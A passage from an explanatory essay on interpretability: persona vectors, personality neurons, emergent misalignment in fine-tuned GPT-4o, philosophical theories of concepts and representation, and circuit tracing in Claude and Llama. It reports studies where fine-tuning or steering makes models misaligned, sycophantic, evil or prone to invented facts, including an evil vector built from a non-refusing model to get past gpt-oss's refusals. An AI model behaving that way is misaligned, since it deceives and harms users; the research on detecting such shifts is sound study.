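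Fine-tuning also seems to weaken good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 entries whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. Steering with some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. But subtracting many of these entries from the original model did little to make it misaligned, so losing them may not be enough to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

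The toxic persona feature may be useful as an early warning of misalignment. In GPT-4o it separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Their behaviour on the prompts changed only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the model trained on insecure code back to almost no misalignment.

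All of this concerns directions in activation space. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the toxic persona feature to particular neurons, and a sparse autoencoder trained from another random start might have split the same behaviour across different features.

### Personality neurons

An earlier study did look for character in neurons. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, used the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer thousands of questions, once as a person with the trait and once as a person with its opposite. For every neuron, they compared how often it was active in the two sets of answers:

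δ = share of tokens with the trait − share of tokens with its opposite

A neuron active on 45% of an extravert's tokens and 30% of an introvert's has a δ of 15 percentage points. A neuron counted as a personality neuron if its δ was above 10 points or below −10 points. Around 20,000 neurons met this threshold, apparently for each trait, or about 4% of the model's neurons.

To make the model more extraverted, Deng and colleagues raised the activations of the extravert neurons and kept those of the introvert neurons at or below zero. This method averaged 9.43 out of 10 on a test that adds the scores for a trait and its opposite. Prompting the model with a detailed description of the personality also averaged 9.43, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61. Changing the neurons can therefore control the model's apparent personality about as well as a good prompt can.

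The size of the group is hard to interpret because it depends on the cut-off. As the researchers lowered the cut-off to include more neurons, the agreeableness score kept rising gradually and the text became less fluent. If agreeableness depended on a distinct set of neurons, the score should have levelled off once the set was complete. The gradual rise fits better with a trait spread thinly over much of the model. Such a trait would also involve far too many neurons for Shilov and colleagues' search to capture, since it limited neuron communities to 128 members.

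The selection may also pick up neurons that respond to writing style rather than personality. Asked whether to join a fitness class, the extraverted Llama wrote about "that group fitness vibe!", while the introverted one wrote that it would exercise alone at home. The extraverted answer is also more informal and excited. A neuron that is active throughout informal writing could easily reach the cut-off, even if it had nothing to do with being outgoing. A neuron that responds only to exclamation marks probably would not, because few tokens are exclamation marks.

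The neurons work less well when the task requires finer control. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) compared Deng's method with changing the model's weights. Changing the weights could move agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, while the neurons covered only 3.0 to 4.2. Sun and colleagues then set all five traits at once. The average correlation between the intended and resulting personalities was 0.43 for the neurons, between 0.58 and 0.65 for the changes to the weights, and 0.83 for prompts. For neuroticism, the correlation for the neurons was −0.07, so they had essentially no control over it. If each trait's group of neurons worked separately, the groups would be easier to combine.

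A trait's neurons also vary with the subject of the conversation. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions into 30 topics and repeated the search for each topic in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. It represented each set of neurons as a point and found that the sets for one trait on two different topics could be as far apart as the sets for two different traits. Sets for similar topics were close together, so the variation isn't random.

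This may exaggerate how much the personality neurons change. The points were based on how often each selected neuron was active, without subtracting its activity under the opposite personality. For example, a neuron might be active on 60% of an extravert's tokens and 40% of an introvert's when the topic is travel, and on 30% and 10% when the topic is finance. The difference between the personalities is 20 percentage points for both topics, but the neuron's position on the map changes because it also responds to travel. The comparison also used the largest distance between topics, which doesn't measure how far apart a typical pair is.

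Still, taking the topic into account improved control a little. Wei and colleagues built a method that identifies which topics a new question resembles and steers mainly with the neurons for those topics. It scored 9.59 on Deng's test, versus 9.43 for one fixed set of neurons per trait. Deng and colleagues found most of the trait neurons in the later layers, while Wei and colleagues found the highest concentration in the middle layers, although both used the same cut-off and partly the same model.

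### Forcing a neuron

An experiment that appeared online in October 2026, without peer review, tested all 442,368 feed-forward neurons of a language model one at a time. The experimenters pushed each neuron up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Some neurons may have done this in both directions, so between 3.9% and 7.7% of the neurons can produce such a persona.

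A single neuron can change what a model says about itself, but this doesn't mean that the model stores characters in single neurons. Pushing a neuron hard enough often disrupts the answer. Another 35,074 replies were off topic, slightly more than the number with a persona. A disrupted model might name some character just because it no longer keeps to its usual one. Pushing the model equally far in random directions would show how often this happens.

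A more basic limit is that setting a neuron's activation by hand also makes its input weights irrelevant. The experiment then amounts to steering along the neuron's output weights and would give the same result even if the neuron were never active in ordinary use. Deng's method has a milder version of this problem. It adds to each selected neuron's activation up to 1.4 times the level that the neuron normally exceeds on only 5% of tokens, with larger additions for larger δ. For a neuron with a δ of 30 points, the addition is about 1.1 times that level, which usually takes the neuron beyond its normal range.

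If forcing a neuron to activate makes the model call itself a pirate, researchers could check whether the neuron is normally active when a user asks for a pirate's voice, and whether ablating it while the model is playing a pirate weakens the character. A neuron that passes both tests contributes to the character in ordinary use, while one that passes neither only has output weights that happen to point in a suitable direction.

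### Do character traits cluster?

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A language model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait with and without steering, on a scale from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added at most 10 points. A trait was steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points. The rest were intractable, usually because steering had too little effect.

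| Kind of trait | Number | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Natural in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| General, such as sarcasm | 19 | 3 | 7 |
| Teaching, such as patience | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Working on tasks, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The natural traits are mostly ones people would want in an assistant. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, and six of these were the ones that both models showed by default. Steering had its largest effects on exaggeration, rudeness, invented facts and flattery. In this sense, traits do fall into two groups, those that training has made part of the model's normal behaviour and those it has mostly left out. Zeng and colleagues link the first group to the assistant axis, which Lu and colleagues identified in 2026 as a direction for a model's default character.

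The two groups are partly a result of the scoring, though. A trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so steering will seem to barely affect it. To test whether the default traits resist change, the researchers would have to steer against them, which they didn't do systematically.

A more direct test of clustering is to compare the vectors with each other. Zeng and colleagues took the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and steered with all 171 possible pairs at full strength:

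| Effect of steering with both vectors | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits remain strong | 64 | 0.13 |
| One trait remains strong and the other weakens | 67 | −0.02 |
| Both traits weaken | 40 | 0.24 |

The average similarity over all pairs is about 0.10. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the vectors have something in common. But the average would also be this low if a few traits formed tight groups and the rest were unrelated. Testing whether the traits cluster would require comparing the 171 separate values with a suitable baseline.

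The pairs that cancelled each other out had the most similar vectors on average. This is surprising, because Ma and colleagues' theory implies traits with similar vectors should be easy to combine and opposed ones should conflict. The pairs that failed include evil with anger and evil with sarcasm, which occur together in fictional villains and in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Adding two similar vectors steers the model more strongly, which could damage the text, but the difference is too small to explain much. For vectors of equal length, the sum is 1.57 times the length of one vector at a similarity of 0.24 and 1.50 times at 0.13.

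None of the pairs that included a natural trait failed this way. That might mean default traits keep the model stable, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, but only three of the 19 traits were natural in Qwen, so the pattern depends heavily on those three.

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence for grouping than these pairs, because traits change together without anyone targeting each one. To map the groups, researchers could steer with one vector at a time, at moderate strength, and measure its effect on all the other traits. Traits that consistently rise and fall together would form a cluster in the model's behaviour, even if their vectors were nearly at right angles.

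### Trait, tone or prompt

A persona vector contains everything that consistently differs between the two kinds of reply. If empathetic replies are also warmer in tone, then

v = empathy + warm tone

and more questions won't separate the two, since averaging removes only the differences that vary from reply to reply. The vector may also include traces of the instruction itself, such as the fact that the model is playing a part. All vectors made with such prompts could share that component, which might account for some of the similarity among the 19 traits.

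Several results suggest that tone is part of what these directions capture. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o, six had some connection with sarcasm, and three more with fiction or narration. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work on activations had found persona and style entangled, and tries to separate them. It also requires comparing every persona direction with random directions, because disturbing the activations can change a model's behaviour whatever the direction means. Zeng and colleagues made no such comparison. In gpt-oss-20b, their humour vector lowered the humour score by an average of 27 points.

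The extraction prompts can't explain everything. The toxic persona feature came from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, and its activation rose on questions that didn't ask the model to play a character. The usual prompts also failed on the original gpt-oss, which refused to write replies as an evil assistant, so Zeng and colleagues had none to average. They made the vector from a modified version of the model that didn't refuse, then added it to the original. With the best settings, the score for evil averaged 62. The standard deviation was 44, which is close to the largest possible on this scale, so most replies must have been either extremely evil or not evil at all. In some cases, the model began to reason towards a harmful answer and then refused. The vector therefore works mainly by making an extremely evil reply more likely, rather than by making every reply somewhat more evil.

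Researchers could separate sycophancy from tone by writing four kinds of reply to a false claim: warm and agreeing, warm and disagreeing, cold and agreeing, and cold and disagreeing. A sycophancy vector should distinguish agreement from disagreement whether the reply is warm or cold. Steering with it should make the model agree with false claims more often without making it friendlier. The same replies would also help sort Deng's 20,000 neurons, because a neuron that is equally active in both kinds of warm reply is responding to the warmth.

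## When does an internal pattern count as a concept?

Under a loose definition such as Feldhus and Kopf's, any neuron, group of neurons, direction or cluster of patterns that people can describe may count as a concept. Philosophers and psychologists usually require more, but they disagree about what a concept is and about how something inside a mind or machine can stand for something outside it.

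### What kind of thing is a concept?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. According to the standard view in cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation, something physical in the thinker that refers to things in the world. An activation pattern is at least the right kind of thing to be a concept in this sense.

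Some philosophers, such as Michael Dummett, identify concepts with abilities instead. Having the concept of a cat then means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some conclusions about them. Dummett thought that inner representations couldn't explain such an ability, because their meaning would need explaining too. If he was right, no cluster of neurons is a concept, although a cluster may help give a network the ability.

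If having a concept depends only on abilities, a machine can have one whatever happens inside it. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its answers about cats could be as good as anyone's, so a person who denies that it has a concept of cats must think that its inner workings matter. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares language models with this machine.

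Others, such as Christopher Peacocke, think of concepts as abstract meanings that exist whether or not anyone ever thinks of them. A network might grasp such a concept, but it couldn't contain one.

### Which theories fit clusters?

According to the classical theory, a concept has the structure of a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man. By contrast, a cluster of activation patterns usually has a dense middle that thins out gradually, with no clear point at which membership ends.

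Human concepts are also hard to capture in definitions. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to define knowledge and still disagree. Definitions also don't explain why people consider an apple a more typical fruit than a plum, or why they are quicker to say that an apple is a fruit.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people categorise things using prototypes. A prototype is a set of properties that members of a category typically have, and a thing belongs to the category if it has enough of them. A penguin can't fly, as birds typically do, but it has enough of the other properties to count as an atypical bird.

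A cluster of shared traits looks most like a concept under prototype theory. The middle of the cluster corresponds to the prototype, and examples farther from the middle are less typical. CLIP's Trump neuron fits this theory well because it responds most strongly to Trump and less strongly to people around him. Cammarata's chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" does not fit, because its last link wouldn't have enough of the prototype's properties.

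A related theory is that people remember a few individual examples, called exemplars, and compare new things with them. Suppose someone remembers a small metal spoon and a large wooden one. If we write size and material, in that order, as 0 or 1, the two spoons are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5). A small wooden spoon, at (0, 1), is 0.71 from the average, as are both remembered spoons. All three are therefore equally typical if typicality depends on distance from the average, but the small wooden spoon is less typical if it depends on distance from the nearest exemplar, because it is 1 unit from both. Researchers lose this kind of information when they reduce a set of activation patterns to its average, as they do to make persona vectors.

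Both theories have difficulty with cases where people look past appearances. If a surgeon made a dog look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, would say it was still a dog. Supporters of the theory theory explain this by comparing concepts to the terms of a scientific theory. People know, for instance, that a flu virus causes a runny nose, not only that the two go together. A cluster can show which properties go together, but not which of them the network treats as causes.

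The theory theory makes it hard for two people to share a concept, because a concept's meaning depends on its place in a set of beliefs, and no two people believe exactly the same things. If the same were true of networks, a network's concept of a dog might change at every training checkpoint, even if the network kept classifying dogs the same way.

Jerry Fodor avoided this problem by arguing that a concept such as "dog" gets its meaning from its connection to dogs in the world, not from any inner structure. This theory, called conceptual atomism, builds on Saul Kripke's argument about names. Someone may know Gödel only as the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. If it turned out that someone else had made the discovery, the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel. For an atomist, it makes no difference whether a network's pattern for "dog" is close to its pattern for "wolf"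 or "lorry".

Many researchers now accept that prototypes, exemplars and theories all play a part in how people think. Edouard Machery concluded in 2009 that these are too different for "concept" to be a useful scientific category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead proposes keeping "concept" for the representation and using "conception", the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term, for the information that the representation gives access to. A person's conception of dogs might include a prototype, some remembered dogs and a little biology.

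By this distinction, a cluster of related features is more like a conception than a concept. The cluster can show what a network associates with dogs, but the concept would be whatever the network uses to refer to dogs.

### What makes an inner state stand for something?

One answer is covariation, meaning that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. In 1981, Fred Dretske developed this idea using the mathematical theory of information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains the usual measure, mutual information:

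I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain the value of X is on average. H(X | Y) measures how much of that uncertainty remains after learning Y.

The cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 shows what is wrong with this answer. Imagine 100 pictures: ten of cats, ten of cars, five of other things with a V shape, such as the corner of a pool table, and 75 with no V shape. Suppose all the cats and cars show a V, and the neuron is active on exactly the 25 pictures that have one. Its activity then carries the following information about three properties:

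| Property of the picture | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Shows a cat | 0.23 |
| Shows a cat or a car | 0.54 |
| Shows a V shape | 0.81 |

If a neuron represents whatever its activity carries the most information about, none of its responses can count as an error, because the property that matches its activity perfectly will always score highest. Suppose a neuron responds to V shapes and also to one picture of a foggy field. "V shape or that foggy field" would score higher than "V shape", so the foggy field would be part of what the neuron represents, as would anything else that activated it.

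Representations can normally be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts measles spots with a sentence. If Colleen's spots really indicate measles, she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" may be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's notion of information is like the spots, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. A theory of representation therefore needs something besides information to explain error.

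Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in someone's brain usually occurs when they see a dog, but a fox in bad light also causes it. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But why doesn't it mean "dog or fox", in which case the person was right?

One proposal is that a state means only what causes it under normal conditions, which would exclude the fox in bad light. But even a dog in good light causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so the state might mean "dog-like image" rather than "dog". Similarly, if a language model is trained only on text, a neuron that responds to passages mentioning dogs might represent the animals or only the passages. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

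### Functions and errors

Another way to explain error is to give the state a function. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. Because of that function, a thermometer that shows 10 degrees on a hot day is in error, whereas a rock that stays cool is not.

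People give the thermometer its function. Researchers who use a neuron to detect cats give it a function in the same way, but this can't settle what the neuron represents for the network. Teleological theories therefore look for functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. As *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains, the main function of the salivary glands is to secrete saliva, because natural selection favoured them for this effect. On teleological theories, a representation's meaning depends at least partly on such functions.

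Learning can also produce functions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains representations as internal states that have a usable relation to the world and help perform a task, where natural selection or learning has made the performance of that task stable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training also gives a network's internal states functions, because it selects them for their effects on the output.

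It isn't always clear which stage of training gives a pattern its function. A chatbot first learns to predict text and is then trained further with other goals, so a pattern might acquire one function in the first stage and a different one in the second.

### Cats, cars or a V?

The cat and car neuron could represent cats and respond to cars by mistake. On a functional theory, this would be true if training had kept the neuron because it helped the network recognise cats, and its response to cars was an unhelpful side effect. But InceptionV1 also had to recognise cars, so the response to them was probably useful. Researchers could test this by ablating the neuron and showing the network pictures of cars. If the network then recognised cars less well, there would be little reason to call the response a mistake.

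That leaves "cat or car" and "V shape". The neuron's response to the pool table is a mistake if the neuron represents cats and cars, but correct if it represents a V shape. The network's training may not settle which label is right, because detecting V shapes could be how the neuron helped the network detect cats and cars. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. The frog's inner state might represent a fly, food or just a dark speck.

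Some functional theories emphasise how the network produces a state, and others emphasise how it uses the state. The first kind favours the V shape if the neuron's input weights respond to it. The second kind favours "cat or car" if later layers use the neuron only to recognise cats and cars. If later layers also combined the neuron's output with other shapes to recognise trains and pool tables, the V shape would fit both kinds of theory.

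Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependency. A fox can cause the dog state only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. This seems to favour the V shape again for the neuron. If it lost its response to V shapes, it would presumably stop responding to cats and cars, but it could stop responding to cars and still respond to other V shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution to the disjunction problem has won general agreement.

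There may not always be a single right answer. Bergman argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that some representations have indeterminate meanings. If this neuron is one of them, Cammarata could be right about the V without earlier researchers being wrong about the cats and cars.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from this debate into tests for networks. She proposed that a set of activation patterns represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria, each of which depends on a particular task:

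- **Information.** The patterns carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** A pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property on a particular input.

A probe that predicts a property on new inputs is enough to show that the activations contain information about that property. The better the probe predicts it, the more mutual information the activations and the property must share.

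To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes can no longer read the property from them as confidently. The change should leave everything else the activations represent intact. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes only the information about singular and plural, the two words should end up at about 50% each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also make the output worse, but it wouldn't show that the model had been using that information.

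Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite kind of intervention, one that corrects a mistake. In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original pattern misrepresented the word. A pattern that contains no information about parts of speech can't misrepresent them in this way.

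Nobody can check every probe or every other property, so Harding treats her tests as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. She also sees the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

The tests don't easily settle what the cat and car neuron represents. If the network mistakes a pool table for a car, and silencing the neuron corrects the mistake, then the neuron seems to have been wrongly signalling a cat or a car. But silencing it also removes information about the V shape, and Harding's tests require an intervention to change one property without changing others. That may be impossible when both properties depend on a single neuron's activation. With many neurons, a researcher has more room to change one property without disturbing the other.

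### Information that the network can use

Yetman gives slightly different conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use this information to behave reliably in relation to it, and the state must help cause that behaviour.

The last condition excludes information that is present but not used. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the printer's ink. Someone finding their way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the ink. Many directions in a network could be like the ink, in that a probe can read them but nothing in the network uses them.

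Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, but they are still using the map. A network could likewise represent something and use the representation badly, so poor performance on a task doesn't prove that the representation is missing.

The same reasoning applies to distances between patterns. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a relation between patterns represents a relation between things only if the network computes with it. Attention can do this because it compares activation patterns by calculating a dot product, which depends partly on how closely their directions match. A network without such an operation could place "dog" near "wolf" without representing that dogs resemble wolves. So when researchers find a cluster using their own measure of distance, the network may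 not compute with the closeness they measured.

### Combining concepts

A state can represent something and still not be a concept. English speakers hear a clear difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they may not be able to use the underlying representation in deliberate thought. The same may be true of many neurons. For example, a neuron that detects suffixes could meet all of Harding's criteria and still do only one fixed job.

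Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) holds that a thinker must be able to combine concepts freely. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry must also be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tall. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against neural networks, based on a property of thought called systematicity. For example, people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a symbol system with rules of combination explains this, while a network could just as well learn one sentence without the other.

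Directions don't guarantee free combination either. Suppose a network represented "the dog bites the man" by adding the directions for "dog", "bites" and "man". Addition gives the same result in any order, so the sum for "the man bites the dog" would be identical. The network also needs to record who bites whom. Transformers may be able to do this, since they keep a separate residual stream for each token, but a list of active features wouldn't show it.

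Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system might have it as a goal, believe it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies a system's concepts, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to whole propositions.

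Beliefs also need tests of their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's criteria of information and use. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart among hers, because they concern how beliefs fit together. For example, a model that represents a claim as true shouldn't also represent its opposite as true.

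Many philosophers and psychologists also connect concepts with inference. Someone who has the concept of a whale might be disposed to conclude that any whale is a mammal. But it is hard to say which inferences are essential, because people can be badly wrong about what they are thinking of. A person who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles, when it actually affects joints, can still have a concept of arthritis. Fodor took such cases to show that meaning doesn't depend on inferences at all.

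### The case for concepts in language models

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some features of language models are functionally similar to human concepts. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. The feature therefore responds to the bridge in very different forms, and specifically to the bridge, as a concept of it should.

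The feature also affects Claude's output. When Anthropic set its activation to ten times the usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz see this as evidence that the model uses the feature, and suggest that the answer illustrates the difference between correct and incorrect uses of a concept.

The steering result is weaker evidence than the range of inputs that activate the feature. Setting the feature so far above its usual maximum has the same drawback as forcing single neurons. Since the researchers imposed the activation, the odd answer doesn't show that the model misapplied a concept. A more informative test would be to find a text about another bridge that activates the feature by mistake, then correct the activation and check whether the model's answer improves.

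Beckmann and Queloz's argument also concerns directions that a sparse autoencoder found, not single neurons or clusters of neurons. They accept superposition as a working hypothesis and think it makes matching neurons with features effectively impossible. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the argument might apply to some of them too, but it would need the same evidence, including evidence that those neurons respond to very different appearances of one thing.

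### Conditions from weak to strong

Most of the following conditions add something to the ones before them. Similarity is an exception, because a network can use a category whose members have quite different patterns.

| Condition | Who could accept it as enough | Why others would not |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern carries information about a category | Researchers who call any readable feature a concept | Smoke carries information about fire, and the network may never use the information |
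| Members of the category have similar patterns | Prototype theorists, if the similarity determines how the network classifies new examples | The network may not compute with the similarity, and atomists consider it irrelevant |
| The network uses the information in reliable behaviour | Yetman, for representation | It sets no standard for when the pattern is wrong |
| The pattern can be wrong about the category | Harding and supporters of teleological theories, for representation | A detector of the sound "r" could qualify, although it may play no part in thought |
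| One pattern covers very different appearances of the same thing and affects what the model does | Beckmann and Queloz, for something that works like a concept | The pattern may work only in a few fixed combinations |
| The pattern combines freely with others | Atomists, if it also has the right connection to the world | The network may be unable to draw even obvious conclusions about the category |
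| The pattern supports the right inferences | Theory theorists and others who connect meaning with inference | People can have a concept and still be badly wrong about what it refers to |

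## Do language models use their internal patterns as concepts?

Researchers can test the stronger conditions for a concept by moving a pattern from one prompt to another, or replacing it with a different one, and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected.

### One adder for numbers and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama gets 82% of these right when the interval is at most a year. It adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving six places around it.

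The researchers located the addition by copying activations between prompts. They used a search procedure to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the month, the interval or the result. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could replace the month or the interval this way with over 95% success. Just after it, replacing the month mostly failed, but they could replace the result, so the model combines the month and the interval in that part of the layer.

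When researchers copied Llama's internal pattern for the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Copying the pattern for the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. So at this stage the pattern stands for the number 14 and not yet for February.

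The layer's calculations depend mostly on 28 of its 14,336 neurons. All 28 matter for ordinary addition, while 16 of them also matter for months and 15 for weekdays. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing the rest of the layer's neurons left accuracy at 86%. Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their attribution score.

The 28 neurons fall into groups, each with its own period. The neurons with period 10 respond in the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Together, their contributions to the residual stream point to a position on a circle that takes ten steps to go around:

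angle = 360° × sum ÷ period

| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 13 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 234° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° |

The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10, but not on the circle for period 20. The circle for period 2 puts 13 and 14 on opposite sides, which helps the model avoid answers that are off by one. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with this period, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as January or March instead of February.

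These neurons form real groups, but the members of a group share a remainder after division, which few people would call a high-level trait. The periods also suit ordinary numbers rather than months, which would naturally have a period of 12. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), fine-tuned versions of Llama have roughly the same periods, but more pronounced.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a feature for addition with an even wider range of uses in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the neurons in all the model's feed-forward layers, and traced how the features affect one another. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active in a list of references, just before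 the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998.

### The same parts in several languages

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that several languages share. They use "neuron" for any row or column in a model's tables of weights, including those outside the feed-forward layers. For each of six languages, including English, Thai and Swahili, they collected the neurons whose removal noticeably changes the model's output on sentences in that language. Usually less than 1% of a model's neurons qualified for a given language, and roughly 0.3% qualified for all six.

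Across 20 open models, newer versions tended to have a larger proportion of neurons shared across languages and to do better on multilingual tests. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged the models, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues see these results as a sign of abstract thought that isn't tied to any language.

That conclusion goes too far, because a neuron counts only if it matters for every sentence in the sample. A neuron for dogs would matter mainly in sentences about dogs, so the search would miss it. The shared neurons may do general processing that any text requires. The study's definition of neurons exclusive to one language also rules out only those that serve all six languages, so an "exclusive" neuron can serve as many as five.

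Lindsey and colleagues followed a more specific idea through three languages. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. They then replaced one part of the process at a time:

| Features they replaced | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | "synonym" | a word that means "small", in the language of the prompt |
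| "small" | "hot" | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| language of the prompt | another language | the opposite of "small", in the other language |

The features that replaced "opposite" and "small" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The researchers could change the relation, the word or the language without changing the other two, which is a limited form of the free combination that Evans required of concepts. But they had to make the "synonym" features about four times as active as in the prompt they came from before the model's answer changed.

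The features for "synonym" and "opposite" have opposite effects, but their input directions all have positive dot products with one another. A researcher who grouped features only by similarity could easily put the two kinds in the same group.

### From Dallas to Austin

To make an inference, a model must work out something that the prompt doesn't mention. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Claude answered "Austin". In their trace of Claude's computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features for saying "Austin". Arora and colleagues later found similar groups among Llama's neurons.

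Claude could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link can't explain. But the trace also includes the direct link, so the model seems to use both that link and the two-step route.

In a medical example that involves a longer inference, the prompt describes a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asks which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and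 bile-duct disorders that it had also represented as possible causes. The preeclampsia features therefore helped connect the symptoms in the prompt to another symptom of the same disease.

These examples show that Claude can reason this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the cases where their method worked, and say that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

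### Concepts that a model can put into words

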